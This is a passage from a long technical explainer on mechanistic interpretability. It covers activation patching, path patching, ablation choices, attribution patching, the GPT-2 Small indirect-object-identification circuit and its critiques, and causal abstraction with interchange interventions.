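If the third run moves the answer towards "Paris", the part carries information about the landmark, and later parts use that information. Researchers repeat the third run for every attention head or MLP and plot the results. If they also make a matching replacement in a proposed algorithm, they call the experiment an interchange intervention.

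A common measure is the logit difference, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". To compare results across prompts, researchers rescale it:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}.$$

If the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 2.5 in the patched run, the effect is $(2.5+2)/(4+2) = 0.75$, so the patch has restored three quarters of the difference between the clean and corrupted runs. If one head passes the landmark to another, patching either head might restore 0.75, so the effects of different parts needn't add up to 1 and can't be read as shares of the behaviour.

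The two prompts also determine what patching can find. Both are English sentences about where a landmark is, so patching between them won't reveal the parts that recognise English. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, suggest changing one property at a time. For example, patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt locates the parts that process the language, and patching between "is in the city of" and "is in the country of" locates the part that determines which fact the network recalls.

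The choice of corrupted prompt can decide whether researchers find a part at all. Zhang and Nanda tested GPT-2 Small on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Three heads in the model copy the right name, "Mary", to the output. Patching missed most of these heads when the corrupted prompt changed only the second "John", but nearly every version of the method found all three when the prompt changed the two names at the start instead.

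### Choosing a measure

Researchers could measure the probability of "Paris" instead, but the same change in logits can have very different effects on the probability. If there are only two possible answers, raising the logit difference by 2 raises the probability from 0.2% to 1.8% when the difference starts at −6, but from 27% to 73% when it starts at −1. Each part of a transformer adds its output to the residual stream, so its contribution is usually easier to see in the logits.

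Researchers who measure probability can also miss parts that make the right answer less likely. GPT-2 Small has two heads that lower the score of the right name. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, the right name had a probability of only 3% in the corrupted run, so no patch could lower it by more than three percentage points. The experiment detected both heads when it used logit difference, but only one when it used probability.

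Logit difference can mislead too. In the Paris example, a patch that damages the model until it favours neither city moves the logit difference from −2 to 0. The patch's measured effect is $2/6$, or 0.33, although it has restored no knowledge of the Eiffel Tower. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking the logit of each answer as well.

### Direct and indirect effects

Activation patching is a form of causal mediation analysis, which studies how a cause produces its effect through an intermediate variable, called a mediator. For example, a drug might affect a disease both directly and through a mediator, aspirin, which patients take because the drug gives them headaches. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) treats the parts of a language model as mediators to study gender bias.

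Researchers gave GPT-2 prompts such as "The nurse said that" and divided the probability of "he" by the probability of "she". For this prompt, the ratio was 3.1% to 22.4%, or 0.14. When they changed "nurse" to "man", it rose to about 13.1.

Let $x$ be the nurse prompt and $x'$ the man prompt. Write $y(x', z(x))$ for the ratio when the model runs on the man prompt but one part, $z$, has the activation it had on the nurse prompt. Then

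$$\text{total} = \frac{y(x', z(x'))}{y(x, z(x))} - 1, \qquad \text{direct} = \frac{y(x', z(x))}{y(x, z(x))} - 1, \qquad \text{indirect} = \frac{y(x, z(x'))}{y(x, z(x))} - 1.$$

The total effect in the example is about 93. The direct effect is what remains when the chosen part can't respond to the change of word. The indirect effect comes from changing only that part, which is the same as activation patching.

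The total effect, averaged over many professions, was about 112 in GPT-2 Small and 0.12 in a copy with random weights, so the bias came from training. Vig and colleagues then searched for the parts responsible. On sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people, changing 10 of the model's 144 attention heads had as much effect as changing all of them. The first six heads their search selected were in two middle layers. On the profession prompts, changing about 4% of the neurons had as much effect as changing all of them, and more than half of that 4% were in the word embeddings and the first layer.

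The neurons also had a much larger effect together than separately. When Vig and colleagues changed them one at a time, the indirect effects added up to 4, but changing them all at once had an indirect effect of 112. The researchers concluded that the neurons reinforce each other.

But using a ratio can produce a gap like this by itself. Suppose ten parts each add the same amount to the logit difference, without affecting one another, and each alone raises the ratio by 60%. Their separate effects add up to 6, but together they multiply the ratio by $1.6^{10}$, or about 110, for a joint effect of 109. Vig and colleagues report that their results held up under other measures, so this may not be the whole explanation.

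### Restoring a behaviour and breaking it

The Paris experiment used denoising, which puts a clean activation into a corrupted run to see what restores the answer. Noising does the reverse, putting a corrupted activation into a clean run to see what breaks the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two can give very different results.

Suppose an output depends on two parts, A and B, which are both on in the clean run and both off in the corrupted run. The result depends on whether the output needs both parts or just one:

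| Output | Turn A on in the corrupted run | Turn A off in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| A AND B | Still off | Turns off |
| A OR B | Turns on | Still on |

If a behaviour needs two parts of a network, restoring only one has no effect, but breaking either one destroys the behaviour. If either part is enough, restoring one brings the behaviour back, but breaking only one has no effect. A researcher who runs only one of these tests might therefore conclude that an important part does nothing.

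*PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these methods for non-experts, mistakenly takes an unchanged output to mean that the relevant information is elsewhere. In the AND case, the information is in A, but A can't produce the output without B.

The same problem affects direct and indirect effects. We measure the indirect effect by restoring a part, and the direct effect by holding the part at its old value, which is a way of breaking it. Vig and colleagues found that the heads' direct and indirect effects roughly added up to the total effect, so restoring and breaking gave about the same answer. If we measure effects as differences, an AND has a total effect of 1 but direct and indirect effects of 0, while all three are 1 for an OR.

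Even when restoring one part is enough to recover a behaviour, other parts may still matter. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer detects the combination. Restoring the neuron alone recovers the answer because its stored activation already reflects the information the head copied, but breaking the head still stops the model from giving the answer.

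### Testing one connection

Patching an attention head changes the input to every later part of the network that uses its output. If the model's answer changes, researchers don't know whether the head affected it directly or through another head. Path patching tests one connection by replacing the head's output only in the input to a chosen later part.

Take a two-layer network with

$$y = x + f_0(x) + f_1(x + f_0(x)), \qquad f_0(x) = 2x, \qquad f_1(z) = z.$$

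For $x = 1$, the output is $1 + 2 + 3 = 6$. If we replace the output of $f_0$ everywhere with its value for $x = 0$, the output falls to $1 + 0 + 1 = 2$. If we replace it only in the input to $f_1$, the output is $1 + 2 + 1 = 4$. So the first layer's total effect is 4, and half of it passes through the second layer.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching to trace which heads in GPT-2 Small directly affect the output or each other. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) generalised it in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*. A researcher lists every path that is supposed to matter, then feeds all the others an unrelated input. If the list is complete, the output shouldn't change.

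Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used this method to test the standard account of induction heads in a two-layer model, which holds that the heads use layer 1's output only to identify the token before each position. They scored the account by how closely the model's loss on each token during the test matched its original loss. A score of 100% meant the losses were identical, and 0% meant the match was no closer than when the induction heads were fed unrelated text.

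The standard account scored only 28%. The score rose to 49% when the induction heads were allowed to use more of what the layer 1 heads compute, mainly information about the same tokens. The account identifies some of the right connections, but the trained heads use a lot of information that it leaves out.

### Four kinds of ablation

Researchers sometimes use ablation, which means removing the information a part carries. They still have to put something in its place, and the result can depend heavily on what they choose.

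Suppose a part's activation is 5 on 90% of inputs and 15 on the rest. The next part outputs 0 if this activation is within 0.5 of 5, and 1 otherwise. The table shows how often each kind of ablation changes the next part's output.

| Ablation | Replacement | Inputs with a changed output |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 90% |
| Mean | 6, the average activation | 90% |
| Resampling | The activation from a random input | 18% |
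| Optimal | 5, the constant that does least damage | 10% |

Zero ablation can make a part look very important even if its activation is the same on most inputs. Setting the activation to 0 disrupts the next part, which never normally receives that value. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results in GPT-2 Small and suggested that later parts might rely on an earlier part's average activation.

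Mean ablation removes what varies across the averaged inputs but keeps anything they share, and the part may never produce the average activation, as here. Resampling always uses an activation that the part does produce, but that activation carries information about the wrong input, which can cause errors in later parts.

Optimal ablation replaces a part's output with the constant that keeps the model's average loss as low as possible. This makes it less likely that an arbitrary replacement value caused the damage. But each part requires a separate search, which could find constants that make an incomplete circuit look better.

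Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer patching between two chosen prompts over zero or mean ablation, because patching lets researchers change one property while holding the others fixed.

### A faster estimate

GPT-2 XL has 48 layers with 25 heads each. Patching every head separately takes 1,200 runs for each pair of prompts, and patching individual neurons takes many more. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. It uses the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if an activation changed slightly:

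$$\text{estimated effect} = (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}.$$

Here $a$ is an activation, $m$ is the measure of the output, and the gradient is computed on the corrupted run. The method needs one forward pass on each prompt and one backward pass, which computes the gradients for every part at once. Automated circuit searches can also use these estimates.

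The gradient-based estimate assumes that the output keeps changing at the same rate, however far the activation moves. Suppose $m = \mathrm{ReLU}(a - 1)$, where the activation $a$ is 3 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Patching the clean activation into the corrupted run raises $m$ from 0 to 2, but the estimated effect is zero because the gradient at $a = 0$ is zero. Patching in the other direction lowers $m$ by 2, but the estimate is a fall of 3 because the gradient at $a = 3$ is 1.

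Attention can cause even larger errors. Suppose a head splits its attention between two positions. If one scores 6 points higher than the other, that position gets 99.75% of the attention. Reversing the scores moves almost all the attention to the other position. But the gradient is tiny at the starting point, so the gradient-based estimate of the change is only about 3 percentage points.

Researchers can use the estimates to shortlist parts and then patch those parts properly. This corrects overestimates, but the shortlist may leave out a part that was wrongly scored as zero.

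### When other parts compensate

Wang and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 Small that don't normally copy the right name to the output but start doing so when researchers ablate the heads that usually do it. This is an example of self-repair. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a 2023 study in which other parts made up for about 70% of a removed part's contribution. If a head adds 3 to the logit difference, removing it might lower the difference by only 0.9.

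Researchers can avoid this by path patching from the head to the logits while keeping the other heads at their original activations, so that the backup heads can't compensate. In the example, this would give a direct effect of 3, which is the head's contribution in the intact network. The figure of 0.9 is also correct, but it measures how much the network would lose without the head.

Removing several parts together can also reveal what they do. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small still did well on the task after they removed any single MLP except the first, but could no longer do it after they removed all the later MLPs together. Nobody can test every combination, though, since the 144 attention heads alone form 10,296 pairs.

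### Activations that never occur naturally

A patched network can be in a state that no ordinary input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a network's activations have two coordinates and always lie on or inside a circle of radius 1 centred at the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. Grant and colleagues prove that copying coordinates will eventually produce a point outside the natural range unless that range is a box whose sides line up with the axes.

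They also found unnatural activations in practice when they examined three common kinds of intervention, including sparse autoencoders. But an unnatural activation doesn't always invalidate an experiment, because the changes a patch makes can't affect the output if all later layers ignore them.

Worse, the patch may activate part of the network that natural inputs don't use. Grant and colleagues built a network with three hidden units that assigns an input to class A if the sum of their activations is positive. Natural inputs from class A activate unit 1 or unit 2, while those from class B activate none. Adding the average difference between the classes to a class B input changes the answer to A, as intended. But for one of the two class B inputs, the whole change comes from unit 3, which no natural input activates.

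The experiment therefore appears to confirm an explanation, but the researcher learns little from it about how the network normally recognises class A. When Grant and colleagues moved the altered activation to the nearest mixture of natural class A activations, it no longer changed the network's answer.

An intervention that is harmless in one context can also change the answer in another. Checking every context is impossible, so Grant and colleagues recommend testing it in several and reporting how far it moves the activations from their natural range.

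They also tested a partial remedy for methods that learn which directions to patch, which is to add a training penalty for producing unnatural activations. In a seven-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty made the activations more natural without making the interventions less accurate. But the penalty can't guarantee that the patch won't activate an unused part of the network.

### Finding a fact and editing it

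In 2022, Meng and colleagues used a version of activation patching called causal tracing to study how GPT-2 XL recalls facts. They added random noise to the vectors for the subject of a sentence, such as "The Eiffel Tower", so that the model could no longer give the right answer. They then restored the original activations a few MLP layers at a time. Restoring early and middle layers at the subject's last token did the most to recover the right answer, which suggested that the model recalls the fact there.

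Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment, adding noise to the subject, and got a clear peak around layer 16. When they replaced the subject with a similar one instead, the peak mostly disappeared. The peak was two to five times higher with noise, depending on how many layers they restored together.

Noise may disrupt more than the model's knowledge of the subject. In the sentences about John and Mary, the heads that copy the right name normally gave it 58% of their attention. With noise, they gave 26% to the right name and 21% to the wrong one. When the corrupted prompt contained a real name instead of noise, they attended to the name that was now correct. On some arithmetic tasks, the replacement method also gave the sharper peak. Zhang and Nanda recommend real replacements where possible, but they don't claim that results obtained with noise are illusory.

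Restoring several layers together also made the peak stronger. With noise and windows of three, five and ten layers, the peak was 40% to 75% higher than the sum of the separate layers' effects. So a high score for a window centred on layer 16 doesn't mean that layer 16 alone stores the fact.

If causal tracing finds where a model stores a fact, it should help researchers choose which layer to edit to change that fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) and found that the tracing results did not predict which layer was best to edit.

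One possible explanation is that tracing and editing test different things. Restoring an activation tests whether information the model already has passes through a layer, while editing changes the weights to add new information. Later layers receive the sum of all earlier layers' outputs, so an edit at layer 5 might work even if the model normally recalls the fact at layer 16.

On this view, causal tracing may still have found the right place, but the editing result removes one of the main practical reasons for looking for it. Anyone who wants to edit a fact still has to try several layers to find the best one.

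## What has close study of one behaviour in GPT-2 small shown?

Causal tracing can point to a layer without explaining what that layer computes. Wang and colleagues tried to explain a whole behaviour in GPT-2 Small, from the words of the prompt to the prediction. They chose a task they call indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model should complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". "John" is the subject of the second clause, and "Mary" is the indirect object, the person who receives the drink.

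Wang and colleagues made their prompts from 15 templates, filled with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 Small scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. The researchers claimed that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads together solve the task by roughly this method: list the names, cross out any that appear twice and give the one that remains.

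### From the repeated name to the answer

The researchers worked backwards from the logits, using path patching to find the heads that directly affect them, then the heads that affect those heads, and so on towards the input. They took the replacement activations from prompts with the same grammar but three different names, so no name is repeated. The table lists the heads in the order information flows through them. Head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, counting both from zero.

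| Class | Heads | Role in the example | Where path patching found an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Mark the word after the first "John" as following "John" | Keys of the induction heads |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first | Values or keys of the S-inhibition heads |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", attend to the word after the first | Values or keys of the S-inhibition heads |
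| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the last word, steer attention away from "John" | Queries of the name movers |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Copy "Mary" to the output | Logits |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the score of "Mary" | Logits |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Mostly copy names if the name movers are missing | Logits, after removing the name movers |

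Path patching shows that a head matters but not what it does, so the researchers used separate tests to check the heads' roles. To check that the name movers copy names in general, they took the vector for a name and multiplied it by each head's weights, as if the head were attending only to that name. For the name movers, the name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

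The S-inhibition heads could work in two ways. They could tell the name movers to avoid the name "John", or to avoid the place where "John" first appeared. The researchers separated the two by patching in these heads' outputs from prompts with a different name, a different order of names, or both. The results roughly fitted

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,p + 0.99\,t,$$

where $p$ is 1 if the position information is right and −1 if it points to the other name's place. Similarly, $t$ is 1 for the right name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name in the prompt. Reversing only the position made the model prefer "John", with a measured logit difference of −0.99. So the heads mostly pass on a pointer to a place in the sentence, and the name itself matters less.

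It isn't clear what this pointer contains. Wang and colleagues expected it to be mainly the distance between the two mentions of "John", while *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) describes it as whether "John" came before or after "Mary". Swapping the names within one template changes both, so the result of that experiment can't show which description is right.

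The researchers found the backup heads by accident. When they removed all three name movers to check that they hadn't missed any, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then looked for the heads with the largest direct effect on the output and kept eight, using a cut-off they call arbitrary. Only four of the eight behave much like name movers.

The name "backup" doesn't suit all of them either. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) points out that heads 9.0 and 9.7 are in the same layer as name movers 9.6 and 9.9, so a change to those name movers can't reach them. The third name mover is in a later layer, so heads 9.0 and 9.7 compute the same output before and after the removal.

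### Three tests of the circuit

Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether the 26 heads were enough, whether they had missed any, and whether they had included any that did nothing. Let $M$ be the full model and $F(C)$ the average logit difference when only the circuit $C$ is intact. To measure $F(C)$, they replaced the output of every head outside $C$ with its average over three-name prompts from the same template, but left the MLPs unchanged.

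Faithfulness asks whether the circuit performs like the model:

$$|F(M) - F(C)| = 0.46.$$

That is 13% of 3.56, so the circuit keeps 87% of the model's logit difference.

A circuit can pass this test while missing half the mechanism. If two groups of heads can each do the whole task, either group alone is faithful. Completeness therefore asks whether the circuit and the model stay similar when researchers remove the same heads from both. For every set of heads $K$ in the circuit, the incompleteness score

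$$|F(C\setminus K) - F(M\setminus K)|$$

should be small, where $\setminus K$ means "without the heads in $K$". Suppose a circuit has the three name movers but no backups. Removing the name movers leaves it with little ability to copy names, while the full model still performs well, so the score is large.

Nobody can check all 67 million subsets of 26 heads. The scores were small when Wang and colleagues chose sets at random or removed a whole class at a time. But when they searched for high-scoring sets by adding one head at a time, they found scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's logit difference. One set from this search contained two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head. The researchers couldn't interpret these sets, so the test showed that the circuit was incomplete but not what was missing.

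Minimality asks whether each head $v$ makes a difference in at least one situation. The researchers looked for a set $K$ such that

$$|F(C\setminus (K\cup\{v\})) - F(C\setminus K)|$$

is large. Every head scored at least 1% of the model's logit difference, which is a low bar. The test also ignores the direction of the effect. With the other two name movers already gone, removing 9.6 raised the circuit's logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11. Head 9.6 therefore counts as necessary on the strength of a test in which the circuit did better without it.

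Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative heads. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's. When they removed random sets of heads or whole classes, the simpler circuit proved much less complete, though the search for bad cases found similarly large incompleteness scores for both circuits. Reporting only faithfulness would have favoured the simpler circuit, even though it was the worse explanation.

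### What the negative heads are for

Two heads lower the score of the right answer, which is hard to fit into an account of how the model gets it right. Wang and colleagues speculated that these heads help by making the model's predictions less confident, since training penalises confident mistakes heavily. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied the stronger of the two, head 10.7, on ordinary web text instead of IOI prompts.

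They found that head 10.7 does the same thing almost everywhere. If earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to that earlier word and lowers its score. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. The head suppresses "love", which makes "war" more likely. In the IOI task, the name movers in layer 9 have already predicted "Mary", so the head suppresses "Mary". This suppression usually improves the model's predictions, but it makes them worse on IOI.

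To measure how much of the head this explains, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else it does. At each position, they kept its effect only for the 5% of earlier words that the model was predicting most strongly, and kept only the part that lowered the score of those same words. They then compared the model's predictions with the originals:

$$\text{share explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{change after keeping only copy suppression}}{\text{change after removing the head's direct effect}} = 76.9\%.$$

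This is a much broader claim than "the head lowers the right name on IOI prompts", and it passed a test on text that wasn't chosen to suit it. It still leaves almost a quarter of the head's effect unexplained, and McDougall and colleagues can't say exactly when or how strongly the head will act. Hedging may also be part of the head's role. Removing the head's direct effect turned the model from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident, though they warn this could be a side effect.

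Copy suppression also explains part of the self-repair. When researchers remove the name movers, "Mary" is no longer a strong prediction, so the two negative heads suppress it less. These heads account for 39% of the compensation. The backup heads work differently. The name movers' output normally makes them attend less to the copied name, so they attend to it more when that output is gone.

Wang and colleagues had guessed that self-repair came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. McDougall and colleagues found that copy suppression also occurs, though more weakly, in models trained without dropout, so at least this form of self-repair doesn't require dropout.

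### How solid is 87%?

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the faithfulness of the same circuit in different ways. The score fell when they replaced activations with ones from a random three-name prompt instead of averages, and when they ignored the positions at which each head is supposed to work. It rose when they cut individual connections instead of whole heads. The version that best matches the published claim, with specific connections at specific positions, gave a median score well above 100%, meaning that the circuit gave the right name a larger lead than the full model does.

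The circuit's score even depends on whether we average before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. If we average first, the circuit scores $2/2.25$, or 89%. If we calculate a percentage for each prompt first, it scores 75% and 200%, which average 138%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which gave the lower result.

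Averaging also hides large differences between prompts. Miller and colleagues found that the middle half of the scores could span up to 50 percentage points, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of per cent. The outliers matter less, because the percentage becomes very large whenever the model's own logit difference is close to zero. The spread in the middle half matters more, because it shows that the circuit does considerably better or worse than the model on many prompts. These differences partly cancel out in the average.

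The researchers may still have found the right heads. Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation helps to define the task. With averages over three-name prompts, for example, the circuit doesn't have to determine that the next word should be a name. To include the mechanism that makes the model output a name, researchers would need zero ablation, and would find a different circuit. A faithfulness score therefore means little unless researchers report how they measured it.

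### Sentences that should break the algorithm

If the model rules out every repeated name, it should fail when both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause. The model then chose the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of "John" didn't have this effect, which supported their account. They admit, though, that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

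In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) ran both the circuit and the model on similar prompts. The table gives the logit differences.

| Prompt | Full model | Published circuit | Circuit with added connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| "Mary" appears twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| "Mary" appears three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

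The published circuit did better than the model on prompts that repeat both names, which its algorithm shouldn't be able to solve, because of how the circuit was tested. The original prompts repeat only one name, so the circuit includes connections into the duplicate-detecting heads only from the second "John". When researchers replace all the other connections with averages, they also erase the second "Mary". The heads can then detect only "John" as a duplicate, which always leads to the right answer. In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention about equally between the second "John" and the second "Mary", but in the circuit it attends mainly to "John".

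Nainani and colleagues then searched for circuits that do explain the model's behaviour on the altered prompts. These circuits needed no new heads. Adding 10 connections from the second "Mary", or 20 when there was a third "Mary", made the circuit match the model much more closely. The same name movers and S-inhibition heads again ranked highest.

So the heads generalise better than the algorithm that Wang and colleagues used to describe them. When both names appear twice, an algorithm that removes every repeated name would have nothing left to choose from, but the model still picks "Mary" about 89% of the time. A better description may be that each repeated name triggers some inhibition and the stronger signal wins. S-inhibition heads 7.3 and 7.9 strongly favour the second "John" even in the full model, which helps explain why the model usually picks "Mary". The model also does better when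 "Mary" comes first, and previous token head 2.2 favours whichever name came first, but the researchers didn't work out the whole mechanism.

### The model's mistakes

GPT-2 Small is right so often on the IOI task that a circuit can look excellent without explaining any of the model's errors. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, counted 884 errors in 100,000 IOI prompts. A circuit that always gave the right name would therefore agree with the model 99.1% of the time. The published circuit comes fairly close to always giving the right name. With mean ablation, it agreed with the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong.

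Many of the errors are probably near-ties, where any small difference could change the answer. To control for this, Zhang and colleagues compared the errors with equally close correct answers, and the circuit still did worse on the errors.

They then searched for omitted heads that would bring the errors back, and added 63 heads at particular positions in the sentence. On 26,000 new prompts, the larger circuit reproduced 169 of the model's 225 errors (75%), up from 32, while its agreement with the model on correct answers fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions of the same kind reproduced between 17% and 41% of the errors, so the choice of heads mattered.

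Many of the newly reproduced errors depended on which object was being given. Zhang and colleagues replaced what the added heads read at the object's position with what they would have read there if the object were "snack". This corrected 107 of the 137 errors. When the researchers held the S-inhibition heads' outputs fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. So the object can interfere with the signal to avoid "John", although the published algorithm involves only names. The researchers don't know which property of the object matters.

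The extension has more than twice as many parts as the original circuit, and it mainly explains some of the errors on under 1% of prompts. The smaller circuit is the better explanation of how the model usually solves the task, but it would usually mislead someone who wants to know why the model failed on a particular sentence, because the circuit doesn't fail there.

### What came from returning to the same network

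The route from duplicate detection through inhibition to copying has held up best. Later researchers found the same name movers and S-inhibition heads on different prompts, and explained some of the model's errors as disturbances of that route. The three-step algorithm has held up less well, since it is wrong about sentences with two repeated names and leaves out the effect of the object. Researchers now have a general explanation of the negative heads and a partial one of the backup heads. The MLPs remain mostly unexplained, because every version of the circuit leaves them running.

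A single study probably couldn't have found all this. The problem with the duplicate-detecting heads doesn't occur on the original prompts, and Nainani and colleagues could recognise it because they had a published list of what each head should attend to. The list also helps stop later researchers from choosing heads that suit their theories. *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, which questions whether apparent self-repair is really repair, tested its theory on the IOI heads partly because others had already assigned their roles.

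But these findings don't show that a transformer has to solve the task this way. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained a network only on a simplified version of the task with six names, and it needed just one layer and two heads. GPT-2 Small may use more steps largely because it also had to learn many other things.

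The circuit is now so well known that it has also become less useful for testing whether AI systems can explain networks by themselves. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an account of the circuit by GPT-5, which names several of the right heads and refers to published work on them, but wrongly credits that work to Anthropic instead of Wang and his colleagues, who were at Redwood Research and UC Berkeley.

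## When does a network count as carrying out a given algorithm?

Wang and colleagues described the IOI circuit as an algorithm that crosses out repeated names, but their tests mainly measured which heads matter and how well those heads perform on their own. An algorithm also has intermediate steps that we can change. If we cross out a different name, the algorithm gives a different answer. A network that works the same way should also give that answer when we make the corresponding change to its activations. The theory of causal abstraction turns this idea into a definition.

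### Two routes to one result

The definition comes from research on describing one system at two levels of detail. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) gives the example of 99 people voting on a proposition. The detailed model has a variable for each vote. The simple model has only the result and the number of yes votes in each of three groups of 33.

Suppose the groups cast 20, 10 and 25 yes votes, so the proposition passes with 55. There are two ways to work out what would happen if everyone in the first group voted no. The first is to change those votes in the detailed model, recount, and translate the outcome into group totals. This gives 0, 10 and 25, and the proposition fails. The second is to translate the change into the simple model, by setting the first group's total to 0, and then run that model. If the two methods agree for every such change, the simple model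 is an abstraction of the detailed one.

In symbols, let $L$ be the detailed, low-level model and $H$ the simple, high-level one. The function $\tau$ translates states of $L$ into states of $H$, and $\omega$ translates interventions on $L$ into interventions on $H$. The condition is that, for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ can translate,

$$\tau(\mathrm{Solve}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Solve}(H_{\omega(i)}),$$

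where $\mathrm{Solve}(L_i)$ is the value of every variable in $L$ after the intervention. Geiger and colleagues developed this version in the paper they published in final form in 2025. There, $L$ is a neural network and $H$ is the algorithm that it supposedly carries out.

Some interventions on low-level variables have no high-level equivalent. For example, setting one person's vote doesn't determine the group's total. So the version of the definition that Beckers and Halpern expect to be most useful divides the low-level variables into separate groups, one for each high-level variable, and ignores any left over. In a network, one group might be the neurons that together encode the sum of two digits. If those neurons also encode other information, researchers first have to learn an alignment map that separates it from the sum.

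The choice of interventions and inputs also matters. An older definition, called exact transformation, let researchers choose these freely, so two unrelated models could each count as an abstraction of the other if they allowed only a single input and no interventions. Beckers and Halpern tightened the definition for this reason, but researchers still use slightly different versions. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) points out, for example, that some versions allow high-level states that no low-level state translates into.

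### Swapping a value in the network and the algorithm

To write out $\tau$ for a neural network, we would have to specify which pattern of activations stands for 9, which for 10, and so on. In their 2021 paper, Geiger and colleagues avoid this by using interchange interventions. They run the network and the algorithm on a "source" input, then copy one intermediate value from each into the same system's run on a "base" input. To put a 9 into the network, they use the activations it computes on a source input for which the algorithm's variable is 9.

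Suppose a network adds three digits $a$, $b$ and $c$, and we hypothesize that it first stores $S = a+b$ at a certain location and then adds $c$. We test this with a base input (1, 2, 3) and a source input (4, 5, 6). In the algorithm, replacing the base's $S$ with the source's gives $9 + 3 = 12$. We then copy the activations at the hypothesized location from the source run into the base run and check whether the network also outputs 12.

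A rival hypothesis is that the location stores $b+c$ and the network then adds $a$. For the same two inputs, this predicts $1 + 11$, which is also 12. The experiment therefore can't tell the two hypotheses apart. If we change the source to (4, 5, 9), the original hypothesis still predicts 12, but the rival predicts $1 + 14 = 15$. In general, with a source $(a', b', c')$, the predictions are

$$\text{first } a+b\text{: } a'+b'+c, \qquad \text{first } b+c\text{: } a+b'+c',$$

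and they coincide whenever $a'-a = c'-c$.

Researchers therefore test many pairs. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps on which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. With three digits, there are a thousand possible inputs and a million ordered pairs. If the network stores $a+b$ at the location, the original hypothesis has an IIA of 100%, while the rival's predictions match the network's output on only 6.7% of pairs, by coincidence. If the source is always the same as the base, the swap changes nothing, and IIA is ordinary accuracy.

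IIA also shows that the claim about the first toy adder is false. Unit 1 of that adder holds $a+b$ but has no effect on the output, so swapping it gives the predicted output only when the two inputs have the same $a+b$, which is also 6.7% of pairs.

Chance agreement can be much higher when there are few possible answers. If the algorithm predicts that only 10% of swaps will change the answer, a network that ignores every swap scores 90%. That network scores zero on the swaps that should change the answer, so it helps to look at those separately. IIA is also an average, so it can hide rare but serious failures. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) instead measures the largest mismatch across all interventions, which is a much harder standard to meet.

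### An algorithm with the right outputs and the wrong variable

It is easy to simplify an algorithm too far, even in a network with three neurons. Geiger and colleagues' later paper gives a network that finds the larger of two positive numbers $x_1$ and $x_2$:

$$y_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2), \quad y_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1), \quad y_3 = x_1+x_2, \quad z = \tfrac12(y_1+y_2+y_3).$$

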